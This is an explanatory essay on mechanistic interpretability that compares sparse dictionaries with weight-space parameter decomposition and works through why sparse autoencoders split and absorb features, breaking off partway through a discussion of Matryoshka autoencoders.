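# Whether weight-space decomposition escapes feature splitting and feature absorption

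## What do sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition each take apart?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's internals as well as its behaviour to explain how it produces its output. They first need to find parts among the millions or billions of numbers the network computes with. Its obvious units, such as single neurons or whole layers, often do several unrelated jobs each, so researchers learn a new set of parts from the network, usually with the help of a second model.

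Sparse dictionaries, the older and more popular method, break up a network's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input. Parameter decomposition, which dates from January 2025, breaks up the weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. Sparse dictionaries have two well-known faults. As they grow, they divide broad features into narrow ones (feature splitting), and a unit for a general feature may fail to fire where a unit for a more specific one does (feature absorption). Parameter decomposition's inventors say it does not split features. To judge that claim, or to ask whether the method avoids absorption, one needs to know what each method takes apart.

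### Activations, weights and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds an activation vector for every token, a list of numbers representing what the model has computed about that token so far. The model multiplies activation vectors by weight matrices, which are grids of fixed numbers called weights, to produce new activation vectors. Between multiplications it applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, whose main activation vectors have 768 entries.

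An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all the entries. Much interpretability work starts from the hypothesis that directions are meaningful, so that French text, for example, would shift the activation along one direction rather than set the value of any single entry.

A space of 768 dimensions can fit at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, which works as long as few features are present at once. This is called superposition.

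A toy model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 shows how a layer can carry more features than it has dimensions. The model passes five features through a two-dimensional layer and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the five features, W has two rows and five columns, and b is a bias. Training can space the five columns of W evenly, 72 degrees apart. If each column has length 1 and only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then WᵀWx is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU sets every output to zero except the first, which is 0.69 (longer columns make up the loss). The two dimensions can therefore carry five features, but with some noise, and with substantial errors when neighbouring features occur together.

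### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and its task is to take in an activation vector x and give back the same vector. Each unit of the wide layer is a latent. A latent has an encoder, which determines from x how strongly the latent fires, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the output in proportion to its firing. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the strengths of the latents, none of them negative, and d₁, d₂ and so on for their decoder directions. The reconstruction is then

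x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on firing, with strength λ. The decoder directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f and stretching every d to match. Other versions replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k latents that fire most strongly on an input and sets the rest to zero. Batch top-k applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so one input may use more latents than another.

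On the toy model, a sparse autoencoder with five latents can in principle recover the five spokes. But the researcher has to choose the number of latents, called the width, because the loss does not determine it. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a sparse autoencoder with a width of 16 million for a single layer of GPT-4.

A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer, typically an MLP layer (the part of a language model that processes each token separately). In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent writes to the outputs of several layers, with a separate decoder direction for each. The term "sparse dictionary" covers both transcoders and sparse autoencoders.

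A transcoder comes closer to describing a computation than a sparse autoencoder does, because it stands in for a step that the network performs. But it has its own weights, a much wider hidden layer than the one it replaces, and often a different nonlinearity, so it may be able to compute functions that the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues see this extra capacity as the root problem, because it lets a transcoder match a layer's output while computing it differently. They count feature splitting as one example.

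### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's own architecture and rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each product U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix with the same shape as W. It maps an activation vector x to U_c times the number V_cᵀx, so its output is always a multiple of U_c. V_c is the read vector, since it determines which direction of the input matters, and U_c is the write vector. The remainder Δ is W minus the sum of the subcomponents. Including it makes the decomposition exact by definition, and a term in the training loss keeps it small. The researcher also chooses the capacity C, which is the number of subcomponents available.

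A subcomponent resembles a transcoder latent in that each has one input direction and one output direction. But a latent also has a threshold between the two, which blocks the faint noise from overlapping directions. A subcomponent has no threshold, so it responds at least slightly to almost every input, and a separate mechanism has to determine when the response matters.

The capacity may exceed the number of rows or columns in W, which can seem odd. There is a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, the singular value decomposition, and it never needs more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever are fewer. For the toy model that means two pieces. The toy model has five jobs to do, though, one for each feature, and the sum that matches them is

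W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ + w₅e₅ᵀ,

where w₃, for instance, is the third column of W and e₃ picks out the third feature. When only the third feature is present, the model can do without the other four pieces. No sum of two pieces could have that property, and so a method that has to cope with superposition must allow more pieces than the matrix has rows. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, take these five matrices to be reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms of the toy model.

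There are infinitely many ways to write a weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces, most of them meaningless, and allowing more pieces adds more ways. Since requiring the pieces to sum to W doesn't single out one decomposition, parameter decomposition selects one based on how the output changes when pieces are removed.

For every subcomponent and every token, the method predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent on that token, and a value of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the output the same. Measuring g directly is infeasible because it would require running the network once for every combination of removals, so a separate network is trained to predict g from the activations. In the 2026 work, this predictor is an eight-layer transformer. Its published dimensions imply more than 400 million weights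 in those layers alone, about six times as many as in the whole language model being studied. The values of g are therefore estimates from a large learned model, and their reliability depends on the test used to train it.

The test multiplies each subcomponent by an ablation mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number between 0 and 1. If g is 1 then m is 1, whatever r may be. If g is 0 then m equals r, and the subcomponent may appear at full strength, at half strength or not at all. With g at 0.4 the mask can range from 0.4 to 1, and an r of 0.5 gives 0.7. The remainder Δ always has a causal importance of 0, so the network must tolerate its removal too. The masked pieces then replace the original matrices, with separate masks at each token, and one part of the loss measures how far the output has moved. Another part pushes every g towards 0. A predictor that calls everything important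 pays under the second part, and one that calls too little important pays under the first.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the procedure by four aims. The pieces should sum to the network's weights. The network should need only a few of them on any one input. It should be possible to remove the others in any combination and to any degree without harming the output. Each piece should also be simple, because otherwise the entire network could count as a single component. Under the third aim, two pieces that push the output in opposite directions and cancel out both count as needed, because removing either one alone does harm, even though removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues rest their case against splitting largely on this aim.

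The decomposition of the 67-million-weight model had 38,912 subcomponents available for 24 weight matrices. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above 0 at any one position in the text.

Besides causal importance, Bushnaq and colleagues use a local measure of whether a subcomponent is active. This measure, the subcomponent activation, is V_cᵀx times the length of U_c. It gives how strongly a subcomponent responds to its input activations, even if later layers cancel the effect. Because of superposition, subcomponents respond in this sense far more often than they are causally important. A latent's firing is also local, while causal importance concerns the final output, so any comparison of when latents and subcomponents are "on" has to choose between the two measures for subcomponents.

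### From APD to SPD to VPD

The method has gone through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), developed by Braun and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research, used components that could each span the whole network, so a hundred components took roughly a hundred times the network's memory. For each input, it estimated every component's influence from gradients (how the output responds to a tiny change in the weights), added up the k most influential components, and trained that sum to reproduce the network's output. A badly chosen k gave a bad decomposition, and APD was only applied to toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, which confines each rank-one subcomponent to a single matrix and replaces both the gradients and k with learned causal importances and masks in which r is random.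 SPD was also more accurate on the five-feature toy model, where its pieces came out less than 1 per cent too short, compared with about 11 per cent for APD's. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), released in April 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire and outside collaborators, keeps SPD's approach but adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging values of r, because decompositions trained only on random masks had failed badly under adversarially chosen ones. It also adds the explicit remainder Δ, and a penalty that rises slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent matters, which favours two specialised subcomponents over one that does two unrelated jobs. VPD is the first of the three whose developers have applied it to a full language model.

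The move from APD to SPD changed the unit of counting. A mechanism that needs several ranks or runs through several matrices now appears as a group of subcomponents, which someone has to assemble. The groups were easy to spot in the SPD paper's toy models. The VPD paper supplies a clustering algorithm but rarely uses it, because it found single subcomponents readable enough. Its headline numbers are therefore counts of subcomponents, which may differ from the number of mechanisms.

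### What the authors mean by a mechanism

Braun and colleagues describe parameter components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" and contrast them with representations of properties of the input. Their example is the knowledge that the sky is blue. Even if a network stores this fact with neurons scattered over many layers, they contend that a single vector in parameter space, where each point is one setting of all the weights, would implement it. Changing the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the vector would have no effect on all other inputs.

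This account defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A network may then have a "cat" feature and a "car" feature, but it has no "cat or car" feature unless it contains a mechanism specifically for that combination. This definition is attractive because it depends on the network rather than on what a human finds interpretable.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues formally define components as a network's mechanisms if they sum to the network's weights, few are used on any input, and each is simple. They add that these properties can conflict, so in practice one chooses how much each counts and minimises a weighted loss. Different choices might therefore give different mechanisms. In a toy model, one can compare the result with an answer worked out beforehand, but a language model has no such answer. The VPD paper acknowledges in a footnote that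 it has to assume that mechanisms exist in language models. It also assumes that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input.

The number of latents in a sparse dictionary is the number of directions that proved useful for describing activations at a width somebody picked. The number of components in a parameter decomposition, by contrast, is supposed to be a property of the network. If it is, giving the decomposition more capacity should not raise it. Bushnaq and colleagues mean this when they write that VPD does not suffer from splitting "either in principle or in practice". The SPD and VPD papers both cite *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) on feature splitting. That paper also covers absorption, which neither the SPD nor the VPD paper claims to avoid. This leaves open whether a network does fix the number of its mechanisms, and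 whether that would stop a component for a general feature from dropping out wherever a more specific one is active.

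## Why do sparse dictionaries split features as they grow?

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, and found that wider autoencoders had more latents for what looked like the same thing. One example is base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

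Two of the three features were easy to interpret, since one fired mostly on letters within base64 and the other mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. It fired on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. Together, the three seemed to cover what the original feature did.

Some of these distinctions also appear in the tokens the latents promote. The digit latent promotes digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, which usually merges two consecutive digits into one token, so a single-digit token is seldom followed by another digit. Similarly, a latent in the smallest dictionary for the word "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for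 machine-learning text, in the dictionary with 16,384 latents, promotes "dataset" and "classifier". The splits do not form a strict tree, because latents may also merge from one dictionary size to the next.

### Why extra width pays

The training loss accounts for much of this splitting. For example, a feature might come in two equally common varieties, with activation vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). If a dictionary has a single latent for both, the best direction for it is (1, 0). When that latent fires at strength 1, the squared error is 0.25 for either variety. A dictionary with two latents can point one at each variety, and each then fires at strength 1.12 on its own cases with no error. Both dictionaries have one latent active per token, so the second has a lower loss under a top-k rule. Under a sparsity penalty with coefficient λ, the second dictionary's penalty is 1.12λ instead of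 λ, but its total loss is still lower unless λ exceeds about 2.1, by which point the broad latent would have stopped firing.

A third arrangement, which a person might find the most natural, has one latent for the general feature and one for each variety's difference from it, along (0, 1) and (0, −1). This also reproduces both vectors exactly, but two latents fire on every token. Their total strength is 1.5, compared with 1.12 for the arrangement with two narrow latents, which therefore has the lower loss.

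The gain from width is easy to see in real dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same sparsity penalty throughout. From 768 latents to 98,304 the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. Nearly all of that rise came early. Between 6,144 latents and 98,304 the active count stayed between 42 and 44, and the error still fell from 1.63 to 1.14. (Some of the improvement comes from features that the smaller dictionaries missed entirely, which is a different matter from splitting.)

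Splitting can also lower the penalty without changing the error. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", describe it equally well with one active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, calculate the reduction for two features, A and B. If each has its own latent, the average number active is p(A) + p(B), where p(A) is the share of inputs on which A is present, and likewise for B. A third latent for "A and B" conveys no new information, but if the other two are then restricted to cases where only one feature is present, the average falls to p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B). For example, if A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs and coincide on 5 per cent, the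 average falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that in theory splitting continues until every datapoint has its own latent. Suppose two latents at right angles fire on an activation vector, at strengths 3 and 4, and reconstruct it exactly. The penalty is based on their sum, 7. The vector has length 5, so a new latent pointing in the same direction could reproduce it at strength 5. A spare latent can lower the penalty in this way for any datapoint that activates two latents with different directions.

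The exact stopping point depends on how the data are arranged. Datapoints in the same direction from the dictionary's bias vector can share a latent, and points very close to the bias need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that formed a two-dimensional cross, it used only four, one per arm. A language model's activations are unlikely to fall along so few directions. However, his proof covers plain dictionary learning with an ideal encoder, and a real encoder (one linear map followed by a ReLU) may be unable to pick out every datapoint separately. No one has trained a dictionary anywhere near the stopping point.

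A sparse autoencoder's loss does not depend on how the network uses the activations. Giving (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) separate features would lower the loss just as much if every later layer treated the two alike.

### Detecting splits

Bricken and colleagues found splits by comparing dictionaries of different widths and inspecting their latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) wanted a test they could run automatically on many dictionaries. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They chose the first letters of words as their features because the right answer is always known.

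For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses only k latents to predict whether a token begins with that letter. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Then they increased k from 1 to 15 in steps of one. Adding a second latent barely changes F1 if the first already detects the letter in full, but raises it sharply if the two latents each detect part of the cases. They counted any jump of more than 0.03 as a split.

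In one dictionary for the model's first layer, with 16,000 latents and about 105 active per token, F1 showed such a jump for the letter L but stayed roughly flat for N as k grew. One latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Across the collection, splits were more frequent in sparser dictionaries, which have fewer latents active per token. That fits the account above, because a latent that covers its case alone is more useful when fewer latents can fire at once.

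The test is a rough measure of splitting. Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 by inspecting examples such as the letter L, where the jump in F1 was between 0.05 and 0.1. The test also uses only one dictionary, so it can show that several latents share a feature, but not that a smaller dictionary would have represented the whole feature with one latent. And the extra latent that raises F1 might have absorbed part of the letter feature.

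### New features or finer ones?

A wider dictionary subdivides existing features and also captures new information. Leask and colleagues separated these two effects by moving latents from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, it duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary and should replace an existing latent, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

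Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. On GPT-2, adding latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower that dictionary's error. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 such latents when compared with the 768-latent one. One fired on "make sure", and its closest matches had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent.

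The larger dictionary had 768 more latents than the smaller one, and 657 of its 1,536 latents were new. At this modest size, most of the added latents seem to represent features that the smaller dictionary had missed. The cut-off for counting a latent as new is a rule of thumb, and the right one for the Gemma Scope dictionaries was 0.4. Even when two dictionaries were the same size, about 6 per cent of the latents in one had no close counterpart in the other.

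The effect of much larger widths is less clear. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the width as a fixed number of latents to divide among the features in the data. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent. But some features, called feature manifolds, have several dimensions and a curved shape. The days of the week, for example, lie around a circle in some models' activations. When Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slowly as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. If a common manifold can take up latents in this way, rarer features may never get one.

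In their model, the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features, and the remaining latents divide features already found more finely. In one simulation, a single manifold, the most common feature in the data, was enough to limit a dictionary with 100 million latents to 3 million features.

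Michaud and colleagues report evidence that real dictionaries may not behave this badly. The circle's points all lay at the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let that distance vary, as it would if a feature varied in intensity, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic. Heavy subdivision should also leave many latents with almost identical decoder directions, but few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined had such a close neighbour.

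In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. (Both this work and Michaud's come largely from Goodfire, the company that released VPD.) They measured how many latents were needed to reconstruct the activations for concepts that form manifolds in the model, such as days, years and colours. In principle, a small fixed group could do this, with about as many latents as the manifold's surrounding space has dimensions, but the dictionaries needed far more. Different latents fired for different days of the week. For years, some latents fired on a particular last digit and others on a particular decade. Many latents overlapped and were partly redundant, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

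This makes the reassuring half of Michaud's result harder to rely on, because the dictionaries had not learned a compact set of directions for these concepts. It doesn't show that splitting grows out of control, since the dictionaries came in only two widths, 8 and 16 times the size of the activation vector. Manifolds are a good explanation for a latent that fires on Wednesdays, but they explain less about base64, where letters, digits and encoded text look like separate categories, or about "blue square", which combines two features that were already separate.

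### Is splitting a fault?

Bricken and colleagues were not very worried about splitting. They conjectured that a model has an idealised set of true features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a dictionary with too few latents returns one broad latent per cluster. On this view, narrow and wide dictionaries can both be right, at different levels of detail, so picking the correct width would matter less than it seems. A researcher could start with the coarse latents to see what kinds of behaviour a model has and then turn to the fine ones, much as Bricken and colleagues did with base64. Chanin and colleagues similarly call splitting "not necessarily problematic" in the case of the letter L, because either one latent or a pair might be more useful, depending on the purpose.

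Leask and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether a large enough dictionary would reveal canonical units, as some researchers had hoped. A canonical set would be unique, complete and made up of parts that don't divide further. The novel latents in larger dictionaries show that smaller ones are incomplete. To test whether the latents of larger dictionaries divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder of about the same size.

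The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein. When a language model had to match a latent to the description of its pieces, out of five candidates, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is decent evidence that the pieces are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the larger latent is just their sum.

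The two sides give much the same practical advice, since Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. On eight classification datasets, they found no width that was consistently best. The two sides disagree about whether splitting ends at a final set of true features. If Bricken's conjecture holds, widening a dictionary should eventually stop producing new divisions, because the true features will have run out. Dorrell's result is evidence against expecting this from the usual training loss, which would keep dividing even a good feature if its instances pointed in slightly different directions. Combined latents such as "blue square" also fit poorly with the idea that a wider dictionary gives higher resolution, because a sharper picture of "blue" would show shades of blue, whereas this latent ties a colour to a shape.

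Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a way to tell useful splits from wasteful ones. They count the bits needed to transmit a dictionary's description of an activation. This number is at most about L₀(B + log₂ D), where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits needed for each one's strength, and D is the dictionary's width. A wider dictionary may need fewer active latents, but it takes more bits to specify which ones they are. For a typical GPT-2 dictionary, with 65 active latents out of 25,000, the total is 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would need about 2,000 by the same formula (the paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them). By this standard, a latent for "A and B" is worth having when A and B often occur together, but wasteful when they do so only by chance. The test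 depends on how often features occur together in the data, but a network might still handle two features separately even if they nearly always coincide.

Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that a network lacks the general concept. He shows that a latent firing only when another one does is unstable under the dictionary's loss, whatever the network contains, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. So even if a network represented base64 as well as letters in base64 and digits in base64, a well-trained wide dictionary would tend to lose the general "base64" latent and keep the specific ones.

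## What is feature absorption, and why does a sparsity penalty reward it?

When a wide dictionary splits "base64" into letters and digits, each piece still follows a rule that a person can state. Feature absorption is messier because the latent for a general feature seems to match its label but fails to fire on scattered cases where it should. In those cases, latents for more specific features represent the general feature instead. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. The parent is present whenever the child is, but can also occur without it.

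Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on a typical token. One latent fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A different latent fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". To see whether this latent had taken over the missing information, they trained a linear probe to find the activation direction that marks words starting with S. The "short" latent's decoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it also fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much along that direction as the main latent normally does.

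They then prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the model does use the parent feature on this word, and the main latent's failure to activate is an error in the dictionary's description of the model.

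In absorption, the parent's latent stops firing in some cases where the parent feature is present. The child's latent still fires exactly where it did before, but its decoder now writes the parent's direction as well as its own.

### Why one latent is cheaper than two

Let the parent's direction p and the child's direction c be perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is p when the parent occurs alone and p + c when the child is present. Two latents can describe these inputs in either of the following ways.

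| | Parent latent | Child latent | Strengths on p | Strengths on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | reads p, writes p | reads c, writes c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | reads p − c, writes p | reads c, writes p + c | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the absorbed version, the parent's encoder has a negative weight on c. On a child input it computes (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent latent is off. The child latent fires at strength 1 and writes p + c by itself. Both versions reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbed one uses one latent on child inputs where the plain one uses two.

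Suppose the parent is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent. The average total strength is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 in the plain version and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 in the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues also prove that each step from the plain version to the absorbed one lowers the loss. If the parent's encoder reads p − δc and the child's decoder writes c + δp, with δ between 0 and 1, reconstruction stays exact and the total strength on child inputs is 2 − δ. Training can therefore move gradually from the plain version to the absorbed one.

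Their proof lets the child's decoder grow longer as it takes in the parent's direction. Decoders usually have a fixed length of 1, in which case the child latent has to fire at 1.41 to write p + c. The average is then 0.27, which is a smaller saving but still below 0.30. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for fixed-length decoders in *C2R*. They add that a top-k rule creates the same incentive, since absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

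The arithmetic also explains why the gaps look arbitrary. A dictionary can absorb "starts with S" only into latents for individual S words. It still needs the general latent for S words without their own latents, so the gaps depend on which words the dictionary happens to represent separately.

A heavier penalty may instead remove the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, although it runs the other way, with latents for apple, banana and pear collapsing into one shared direction for fruit. In their model, each active latent adds λ to the loss. If k children are active, describing each separately adds kλ, while a single shared latent adds λ plus an error of α²k, where α is the size of what distinguishes each child. The shared latent gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375.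 Absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense has no such threshold, because any positive penalty favours it when reconstruction is equally good.

### What the ReLU does

So far the parent and child have had the same strength. If the parent has strength a and the child strength s, the absorbed parent latent computes a − s before its ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the latent stays off whenever the child is at least as strong as the parent, not only when their strengths match exactly. A larger negative weight in the encoder would turn it off for weaker children too.

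This causes reconstruction error unless the two strengths always rise and fall together. With a = 1 and s = 1.5, the child latent outputs 1.5p + 1.5c, which contains too much of p and gives a squared error of 0.25. A dictionary can reduce such errors by having the parent latent fire weakly on child inputs. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

### Absorption in toy models

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only alongside the common one (the parent), still on 5 per cent of inputs. An autoencoder trained on this data had the negative encoder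 weight and combined decoder of the absorbed version, and its parent latent no longer fired when the child was present. It recovered the other two features as cleanly as before.

Next they let the parent's strength vary around 1 and got partial absorption. With the child at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The latent's activation falls by as much as the parent's strength does, so at 0.75 it would have been about −0.03, which the ReLU set to zero.

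Absorption can occur even when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. When 5 per cent of the child's appearances were without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both. In a similar toy model, a sparsity penalty four times as strong stopped it from firing on those inputs at all. Absorption is therefore a concern for features that merely tend to occur together, as well as for strict hierarchies.

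Chanin and colleagues still found absorption when they replaced the penalty with a batch top-k rule that allowed two active latents per input on average. Their data had 12 features. The parent appeared on 40 per cent of inputs, the child on 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten features on 15 per cent. If each feature had a latent that fired whenever the feature appeared, an average of 2.14 latents would be active per input, slightly more than the limit. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the parent's latent can stay off whenever the child appears, which lowers the average to 1.90.

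Tying the weights, so that each latent reads and writes along the same direction, removes absorption from these toy models. Absorption requires those directions to differ: the parent latent reads −c but does not write it, and the child latent writes p but does not read it. A tied child latent that wrote p + c would also fire when the parent occurred alone, making the reconstruction worse. Tied weights recovered the true features even with ten features packed into nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero. Separate encoders help to screen out interference between overlapping features, so a real dictionary would lose some accuracy with tied weights.

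### Measuring absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues again used first letters to measure absorption in real dictionaries. For each letter, they found the main latent, or the group of latents if the letter had split. They then listed the tokens on which none of these latents fired even though a linear probe on the activations identified the letter correctly. For each latent that was active on those tokens, they estimated how much removing it would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the wrong letters.

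They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had an effect at least 1.0 greater than the next largest, and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens starting with S and 50 of them are absorbed, the rate for S is 0.05.

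Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B and ones they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Both trends are consistent with the arithmetic, since a wider dictionary has room for more child latents and, as with splitting, saving an active latent matters more when fewer are allowed. Allowing more active latents does not fully solve the problem, because the first-letter latents in those dictionaries missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. No dictionary's best latents classified first letters as well as the probe did.

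This rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role. The measurement also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the text, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, broadened the measure to cover partial absorption, several absorbing latents and all layers. It projects what each latent writes onto the probe's direction and calculates that latent's share of the total. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives one set of thresholds for this kind of test. It counts a case as full absorption if the main latents are almost inactive and the largest other contributor supplies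 at least 40 per cent of the projection. Because this kind of test no longer removes latents, a high share does not prove that the model uses the information.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in all seven types, though only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder. It fell as the number of active latents rose. They focused on Gemma 2 2B because a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, gave substantially different patterns on tests that rely on known concepts, perhaps because it represents things like spelling less reliably. A low absorption score is hard to interpret if the model barely represents the parent feature.

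### Remedies within dictionary learning

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss so that a general latent could no longer go silent for free. They put the latents in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation as well as they could on their own. The first 6,144 had to do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

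loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²,

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂₅ uses every latent. A batch top-k rule keeps the latents sparse.

Suppose the parent's latent is among the first 2,048 and the child's is not, so the smallest dictionary has no latent for the child. On the input p + c, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires, because only c is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now raises the error in the smallest one from 1 to 2.

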